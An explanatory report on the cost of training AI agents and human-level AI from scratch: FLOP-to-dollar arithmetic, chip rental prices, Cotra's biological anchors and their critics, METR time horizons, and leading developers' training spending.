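# The cost of building agentic and human-level AI from scratch, and how it falls over time

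## What building an AI system from scratch involves and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Today's agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve its predictions. A model can have hundreds of billions of them. Building a model from scratch means starting with random parameters and using no other developer's weights or model outputs.

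Estimates of the cost of building an AI system from scratch vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes pre-training SmolLM3, a small language model, using computing time that would rent for under $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Much of the gap is due to SmolLM3 being a less capable system, small enough to run on a phone, but some comes from differences in which costs people count.

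### The stages of development

Before the main training run, a developer has to decide how large the model should be, how its layers should connect and which texts to train it on. Teams can settle few of these questions from theory, so they test the options on a small scale, changing one thing at a time. Hugging Face's standard test trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used for comparisons in this field, and costs less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. For SmolLM3, the company also ran tests on the full three-billion-parameter model, using 100 billion tokens, about 1% of the amount in the main run. Each test is cheap, but the team ran more than 100 of them, and a fault forced it to restart the main run after a trillion tokens. Tests and debugging together took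 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

Alongside this work, developers prepare the training data. They gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or useless material. Increasingly, they also generate text with existing models, which itself uses computing power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the team behind Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to produce synthetic data. A system trained on synthetic text from another developer's model is not strictly built from scratch, and many published training costs don't account for this.

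Next comes pre-training, in which the model processes trillions of tokens, predicting each from the ones before it. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to its scores. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on those models, the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days. The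 team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because theory offers less guidance for post-training than for pre-training.

Developers test the model at every stage. Hugging Face automatically ran benchmarks on each saved copy of SmolLM3. During post-training, developers generally alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

The run that produces the released model can be a small part of the total compute. The final runs for the whole Olmo 3 series took about 1.49 million chip-hours, out of about 13.2 million including development and synthetic data. The comparison is rough because the total mixes H100s with an older type of chip. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found the same pattern at three companies, including OpenAI. SmolLM3 is an exception. Its main run used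 nearly two-thirds of its pre-training budget, but its developers were extending a recipe they already had.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it an agent, developers surround it with software called scaffolding, which gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser, a file store and a way to run code. The model produces text that specifies a tool and an action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task is complete or the budget runs out.

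Scaffolding is cheap to write, but it cannot make up for an unreliable model. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Developers therefore also train models on long tasks, using RL in simulated settings such as a code repository or a copy of a website. These settings cost money to build and run.

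### Four routes to an agent

A developer that trains a model from scratch pays for every stage, but it controls what goes into the model and doesn't depend on anyone else's release. Hugging Face, which trains its own models, advises most teams against training from scratch. It recommends that they first spend a few days testing whether prompting or further training an existing model is enough.

Further training of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, avoids the cost of pre-training and of most of the experiments and data collection behind it, but leaves the developer dependent on whoever released the weights. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to South-East Asian languages took about 76,000 chip-hours, while training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 took about 1.376 million, or 18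 times as much for a model less than half the size. Post-training alone can cost even less. In Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, one researcher reproduced its core stages on a single server in weeks.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It spares the developer much of the work of creating training examples and finding out what good behaviour looks like, and it can also save computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, cites DistilBERT, an early case in which the student kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. DistilBERT was small by present standards, so the ratio may not hold for agents. Distillation also needs a teacher that somebody has already paid to build, and it cannot directly raise the best available level of ability. Developers often combine it with an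 open-weight starting point.

The remaining route is to write software around a rented model. A company sends requests to another company's model over the internet and pays for what it uses, so it avoids training costs. It still pays for engineering and testing, and its bill grows with every task the agent performs. It does not control the model's price or how long the model stays available.

Each of the three cheaper routes requires a model that someone has already trained at much greater expense. These routes let more people operate or adapt an agent, but whether more organisations can build one independently depends on the cost of training from scratch.

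### Counting the operations

Researchers compare training runs from different years in FLOP (floating-point operations) because this unit does not change with prices. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives the total:

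**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then requires a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about four per parameter, bringing the total to about six. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure.

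Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters process any given token, and only those belong in the rule. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate this 18-fold.

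The rule also requires inputs that many companies keep secret. Even the estimates that Epoch AI grades as "confident" could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Its figure for GPT-4 is based on second-hand reports and is graded "speculative", a class where the margin is a factor of about 31. Any dollar cost calculated from such an estimate includes its error.

### Turning operations into money

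Converting FLOP into dollars takes three more numbers: the chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and the price of a chip for an hour. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the formula is:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Training a dense model of about 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP. The original GPT-4, released in 2023, used somewhat more. An H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, it performs about 2.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 8.9 × 10^17 per hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 11 million chip-hours, or roughly 5,200 chips running continuously for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

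The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18.7 million | $28 million | $37 million | $56 million |
| 25% | 11.2 million | $17 million | $22 million | $34 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $12 million | $16 million | $24 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | $11 million | $14 million | $21 million |

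Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for Chinese developers, whose H800 chips match the H100's top speed but have slower connections. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% for models of up to three billion parameters on recent Nvidia hardware, though with only 80 to 160 chips. Utilisation is far lower in RL because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which leaves chips partly idle. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for RL in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about the true figure.

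The method can be checked against SmolLM3, whose three billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens imply 1.98 × 10^23 FLOP. Hugging Face assumed a top speed of 7.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100, which is more cautious than the official figure, and expected 30% utilisation. It calculated that it needed 379 H100s for four weeks. It secured 384, and the run took 30 days with occasional downtime. Utilisation was therefore about 20% of the H100's official top speed.

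Rental prices have been less predictable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 one index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, the example run costs about $31 million.

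A rental price is only one way to value a chip's time. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compared it with amortised cost, which counts only the value the hardware loses during the run. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. They also estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the final run, including energy, was $40 million. The $40 million figure suits a company that will keep using its chips for other work. A newcomer that cannot rent thousands of connected chips and has to buy them would need an amount closer to $800 million. Neither figure includes experiments or staff, which Cottier and colleagues added in a third estimate for a few models.

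### Frontier cost and fixed-level cost

Frontier cost is the cost of training the best model of the day. Fixed-level cost is the cost of training a model to a set level of ability, such as the original GPT-4's scores. Frontier cost rises over time while fixed-level cost falls. Forecasters often misjudge who will be able to build advanced AI because they confuse the two.

Frontier training costs rise because developers keep making their largest runs larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that their training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cost grows more slowly than compute because the chip performance a dollar buys has increased by about 49% a year since 2023. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Under the worked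 example's assumptions, a run of that size costs about $225 million.

The cost of building an AI system with a fixed level of ability falls for two reasons. First, chips improve, although shortages can cancel that gain for a year or more, as in the 2026 chip rental market. Second, software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, reduces the number of operations needed to reach that level. Epoch AI concludes that this number falls severalfold each year, with very wide uncertainty about the exact rate.

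Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year and chip prices stay constant. Matching the ability of the $22 million run would cost about $7.5 million after one year and $2.5 million after two. Over the same two years, the cost of a frontier run that also began at $22 million would grow 3.5-fold a year, to about $275 million. The first developer to build an agent of a given ability, or AGI, pays the frontier cost of that year. A developer that matches it two years later would pay the lower cost, but for an ability that is no longer the best available.

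## Theoretical estimates of the computing power human-level AI would need

The belief that advanced AI would take enormous resources comes largely from the scaling hypothesis, which holds that neural networks become more capable mainly because developers make them larger and train them on more data with more compute, and that doing more of the same could eventually produce human-level AI without a fundamentally new method. Much of the early evidence came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2020 trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose. Ten times the compute cut the error by only about a tenth, so each further cut of that proportion took ten times as much compute as the last. Developers kept scaling up anyway, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown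 about 10,000-fold since 2020.

If ability comes mainly from scale, the organisations that can afford the largest training runs will reach human-level AI first. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) worked with a version of this idea in their policy paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, though their concern was who runs agents rather than who can afford to train them. They proposed ways to track agents, such as attaching identifiers to an agent's actions. They expected companies that serve models to users to account for much of agents' activity, because "the most capable foundation models are only available through deployers". But they did not predict that agents would stay with well-resourced developers. They also discussed people who download an agent and run it on their own hardware, and warned that someone could do this to escape detection.

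### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is the only known system with human-level intelligence, so researchers have long used it to guess how much computing power such intelligence takes. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a brain does.

Carlsmith considered four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain. The first is based on counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method scales up to the whole brain from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, such as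 the retina. The other two are based on the energy the brain uses and the amount of information its cells can exchange. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted the estimate for its own planning, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough.

A single H100 chip almost reaches that speed and rents for a few dollars an hour. But Carlsmith's figure applies only if somebody already has the right software. In machine learning, developers find that software through training, which takes vastly more computation than running the result for a day.

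### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the total computing power needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. This definition differs from that of AGI but comes close in practice, because Cotra thought such a system would have to replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of scientific research.

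Cotra supposed that developers had only the algorithms of 2020 and proposed six reference points from biology. Three of them, the neural network anchors, begin with Carlsmith's estimate. Engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, so Cotra allowed the model 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times the figure for the brain. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, which implied about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Larger models also need more training data, and Cotra estimated how much more from existing models. The formula is:

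**training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points**

where the number of data points is about 1,700 × parameters^0.8. The middle term is the "horizon length", which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She split its possible values into short, medium and long ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. With a one-year horizon, the middle values give about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 10^38 for the long range.

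The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than people, then raised the estimate again, reasoning that if such small runs were enough, some company would already have done one. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept a horizon of years but assumed only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, most of them no more complex than a tiny worm.

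| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27, or 10^28 after the upward shift | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. At the price in the example above, $22 million for 10^25 FLOP, the short-horizon run would cost $22 trillion and the medium-horizon run would cost hundreds of times the world's annual output. The lifetime anchor's run would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion, which the richest companies could pay, but Cotra thought that anchor unlikely. At the medians of the other five anchors, nobody could afford to build transformative AI with 2020 methods.

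### How the curves cross

Cotra converted a compute requirement into a date by projecting the largest amount of compute anyone could buy and finding the year it would meet the falling requirement. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double roughly every two and a half years. The largest budget for a single training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, then grow with that economy at about 3% a year. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every few years, though the exact rate and the limit on total improvement depended on the anchor.

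For example, if the medium-horizon anchor's requirement halves every three years, it falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 9 × 10^33 by 2025. In that year, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves a gap of about 24-million-fold. By 2040, bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms narrow the gap to about 60-fold. It then closes more slowly because spending is near its cap, and the computing power available meets the requirement around 2048. Cotra repeated the exercise across the whole range of each anchor and weighted the results. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the outcome as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

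In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forward to 2040. She had come to think that AI would only need to be able to automate AI research, a lower bar than she had set before, and that developers might reach it with mostly short-horizon training.

Cotra's original forecast seems to have gone wrong mainly in its estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on both spending and chip prices. The prices in the worked example support this, with a dollar buying about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, 4.5 times the 2020 figure. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the real rate was nearer 200%. She had relied largely on one study of image classifiers, then lowered its rate because she thought a broad ability would be harder to optimise than a narrow benchmark. She also said that she had spent less time on this input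 than on any other. With the faster algorithmic progress, "effective compute", which counts both extra computation and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. John Crox put the higher rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got AGI in 2030.

This error matters more to the cost of building AGI than the missed date does, because software progress helps determine how soon small budgets can meet a fixed requirement.

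### Why horizon length made agents look expensive

The horizon length is how much experience a model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. A language model in pre-training gets feedback right after each token it predicts, so its horizon is about a second or less. A model that writes software for an hour and then gets a single pass or fail has a horizon of up to an hour. If both need the same number of data points, the second takes thousands of times as much computing power to train.

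Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed a model with brainpower between a bee's and a mouse's, which would have 3 × 10^9 parameters and use 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. The formula implies that it needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points. If each data point is an hour of play, training takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. If the model got feedback every second instead, training would cost about $56,000. Chatbots therefore looked affordable to train, while agents looked too expensive because people expected agents to learn from long tasks.

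Cotra took horizons of months or years seriously because she thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training algorithms are far less efficient, so she expected developers to train models to be good learners, a technique known as meta-learning. It may take a long time to tell which of two models learns better. Natural selection acts over generations, so Cotra used animals' generation times as a default horizon.

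She also listed ways around the problem. People can reward a sensible step long before its final result is known, as adults do when they praise children for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, and the parts of a job that play out slowly may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, for example, played games that lasted about 20 minutes but reached a strong level with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent reflexes made up for mediocre strategy.

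The average horizon depends heavily on the mix of short and long training tasks. In one of Cotra's calculations, developers devote a fixed share of the data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20%, but only 15 minutes if it is 80%.

Developers have so far tended to use methods that need less computing power, pre-training models first and then applying RL on longer tasks. Today's reasoning models work through problems in chains of short steps, much as Cotra suggested. The problem is smaller as a result, but it remains because RL still yields far less information per operation than pre-training.

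### Testing the idea against METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" that is easily confused with Cotra's horizon length. METR's measure describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's describes how the model learns. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The agent usually finishes much faster than the human.

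That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Cotra, who now works at METR, was also surprised by the progress. She had guessed in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

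Cotra's formula can estimate how much compute such an agent would have needed if developers had trained it only on day-long tasks. Suppose it uses 100 billion parameters on each token and handles three tokens a second. If every data point were a 27-hour task with one score at the end, training would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and 10,000-fold growth since then would put the largest runs today at around 3 × 10^27. Training only on day-long tasks would therefore have needed about 20 times as much compute as the largest runs, and more for a bigger model. Either most of the learning came from quicker feedback or the formula is wrong for agents. In both cases, training an agent that can do a day's work does not have to take as much compute as the pessimistic reading of horizon length implied.

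Task length may still affect how much compute an agent needs. Time horizons have grown about tenfold a year and effective compute about 10.7-fold, which is also consistent with the effective compute an agent needs rising in proportion to the length of its tasks. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because companies do not publish how much of their compute goes to long tasks.

Astral Codex Ten goes further and argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do tasks lasting seconds and are not AGI. This confuses the length of tasks a model can do with Cotra's horizon, which concerns how often a model gets feedback in training. Her short-horizon anchor assumes a training run of 10^31 FLOP, and nobody has yet trained a model on that scale.

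The measurements are also uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

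A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do 27 hours of any job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times know little about the project beforehand, like a new hire. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of work. Models are particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

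*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. This counts more against extending the trend to messy work than against METR's measurements, but people who use time horizons to predict when AGI will arrive usually do extend the trend to messy work.

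### Yudkowsky's objection

"Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", a 2021 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, rejects the whole approach. It argues that the resources one process uses to produce intelligence do not constrain what a different process will use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AGI would arrive by asking when engineers would be able to supply a computer with 20 watts. Counting operations has the same flaw, although it seems more relevant than counting watts. Evolution worked by mutation and selection, while developers use gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter in a direction that reduces the error. There is no known way to convert the computation used by one into the computation needed by the other, and a later method could require a different conversion.

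Yudkowsky also pointed to the record of such forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and expected machines to match people by about 2010. The hardware arrived roughly on time, but human-level AI did not. "It's never worked. It's never going to work," Yudkowsky tells an imaginary Open Philanthropy in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*. Cotra's anchors also differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the answer depends heavily on which biological quantity the forecaster prefers.

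Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that critics had misunderstood the method's purpose, which is to set limits on when AGI will arrive. If training an enormous network by known methods would probably work, then AGI should arrive at the latest around the time somebody can pay for that training. A cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Cotra's probabilities also set a limit of this kind, since she put 90% on the evolution anchor's computing power, or less, being enough.

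The reply is more useful for judging when AGI could be built than who could build it. An upper limit on cost helps to show that AGI is feasible this century, but showing that only rich organisations can build it would require a lower limit, which the anchors do not provide. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still stands on the question of who could build AGI, which is where it matters most for small developers.

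Astral Codex Ten points out that the shift to a new method that Yudkowsky expected has not happened yet, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. His conclusion that AI would arrive before the 2050s has held up better. He argued that it would arrive by then either way, because researchers would look for something better if deep learning turned out to be slow, and deep learning has turned out to be fast.

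### A brain-like algorithm on little hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in part 1 of "Foom & Doom" (2025), "Brain in a box in a basement", that language models will not reach human level and that a different, much more powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He guesses that AGI using such an algorithm could be both trained from scratch and run on something like one consumer gaming GPU.

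His evidence begins with the cortex, the outer part of the brain. People invent languages, sciences and industries that no ancestor had, and each person learns what they need within a few decades. This knowledge can't be stored in the genome, which holds only 750 megabytes and also has to describe the rest of the body. The cortex must therefore use a fairly compact, general method of learning, which researchers could in principle work out.

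Byrnes then argues that today's scaling curves apply only to today's algorithms. Kaplan and colleagues found that an older type of network followed a worse curve than the transformer, the design behind current language models. A new type could follow a much better curve, and researchers couldn't predict this from any amount of data on transformers. He also expects that it will take very little further research to get from the first version that attracts attention to one that far surpasses people. If so, small groups could succeed before governments or large companies noticed.

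Without Cotra's thousandfold penalty, the lifetime anchor implies a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. At the worked example's rates, that takes about 1.1 million H100-hours, or seven weeks on a thousand chips, and costs $2.2 million, which a well-funded start-up or a university could afford. Byrnes's guess that one gaming GPU would be enough is a stronger claim. At 10^14 FLOP per second, the GPU would need about three centuries to perform 10^24 operations, so the guess requires the brain's useful computation to be well below Carlsmith's central figure, or the machine to learn from far less than 32 years of experience.

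Cotra had already given reasons to doubt the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Human-made versions of things found in nature tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources to produce as the natural ones. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about objects, faces and language that took a very long time to evolve, even if they take up little room in the genome. And if a few million dollars were enough, companies with billions to spend would probably have built human-level AI already.

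Byrnes can answer much of this. The figures for GPT-3 and AlphaStar are for algorithms he expects a better one to replace. That algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it, and companies cannot buy a method that nobody has discovered. The argument about inborn assumptions is harder to answer, because finding even a short program can take an immense search.

Nobody has shown such an algorithm working. Neuroscientists don't understand the cortex's method well enough to copy it, and no small system has shown general abilities that could compete with those of large models. Since early 2025, language models have progressed from hour-long to day-long software tasks, which weakens the claim that their approach will stall before it reaches human level. The brain is still good evidence that general learning with little computing power is physically possible, but poor evidence about when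 anyone will achieve it. Anyone forecasting that only large developers can build AGI has to allow for that possibility, but can't reliably estimate how likely it is.

### The anchors and real training runs

Actual training runs have already exceeded some of the lower estimates. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about three times the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra estimates for a human lifetime, and Llama 3 used 38 times that estimate. If the largest runs now use around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, they have also passed the lifetime anchor's original median and are within a factor of about three of the adjusted median.

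The anchors, however, assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to account for newer models' better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI, then after six years one operation achieves as much as about 700 did in 2020. A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP is then equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is a fifth of the short-horizon median and far above the lifetime anchor. The medium-horizon anchor is still about 14,000 times larger than that, or around four years of growth at the recent rate if money, chips and power keep up. This conversion is rough because nobody knows whether savings measured on language models would carry over to a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters.

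With the same adjustment, the cost for a developer starting today varies widely by anchor. The short-horizon anchor implies about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, or $30 billion, for the final run, and the medium-horizon anchor implies about $90 trillion. The lifetime anchor's original median implies only about $3 million. Many organisations have spent more than that without producing AGI, so this estimate can be right only if what they lack is an algorithm.

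## What leading developers spend, from cost models and company accounts

Estimates of the price of human-level AI based on biological anchors range from a few million dollars to more than the world could pay. Developers' actual spending is better documented. Researchers can estimate the cost of a training run from the chips and time it took, and several companies have published accounts to sell shares. An estimate for a single run leaves out most of the research behind it, while a company's total also includes the cost of serving customers and developing models not yet released.

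### Training costs from 2015 to 2023

The most thorough study of individual training runs, by Cottier and colleagues, covers 41 models released between October 2015 and December 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at the time. They combined records of each model's chips and training time with 142 historical hardware prices to estimate the cost of each run in three ways.

The preferred method counts the amortised cost of hardware, plus energy. Chips and servers lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear, so a three-month run uses up about 8% of the hardware's starting value. The second method uses cloud rental prices. The third adds the cost of experiments and research staff's pay, but it requires so much detail that the team applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

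Whichever way the team measured cost, including the price of buying the hardware outright, it grew at a similar rate:

| What the estimate counts | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware value lost, plus energy | 2.4-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without Google's own chips | 3.0-fold | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
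| Buying the hardware | 2.5-fold | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

The trend is more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model, because the methods give different costs but very similar growth rates. The main weakness is the production cost of Google's chips, which the team had to estimate because Google did not sell them.

On average, 44% of the amortised cost of a run went on AI chips, 29% on the rest of the servers and 17% on the network connecting them. About 10% went on energy, so cheap electricity would save a small developer little.

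Staff account for a much larger share of the cost. For the four models in the fuller estimate, research staff made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Without company shares, which form a large part of researchers' pay, the staff portion falls to 19–33%. These figures are rough because the team assumed median total pay of $330,000 a year and, for every model except Gemini Ultra, that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the project.

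### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

GPT-4 was the most expensive run in the study, at $40 million in amortised cost. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from its release in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would then be able to train frontier models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected a run to cost close to a billion dollars as early as 2024. OpenAI seems not to have spent that much on a run that year, since Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind its 2024 releases cost about $500 million combined.

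Costs have since grown faster than the forecast assumed. Growth of 3.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's latest figures, would take GPT-4's $40 million to about $4.4 billion by December 2026. This rate differs from Cottier's perhaps partly because Epoch AI's compute trend covers language models since 2020, while Cottier's study goes back further and includes game-playing and image systems.

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders cannot be certain which is the largest. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok-3, the largest run today would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate based on GPT-3 is 3 × 10^27. At the worked example's rates, renting the compute for runs of this size would cost $4 billion to $7 billion, and the amortised cost would be roughly half that.

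This range may be too high, for two reasons. First, a run of 2 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP at 25% utilisation would occupy the largest data centre Epoch AI knows of for two to three months. That data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Second, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, and a tenth of the research money to final training runs, as in earlier years, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would together cost about $2.5 billion.

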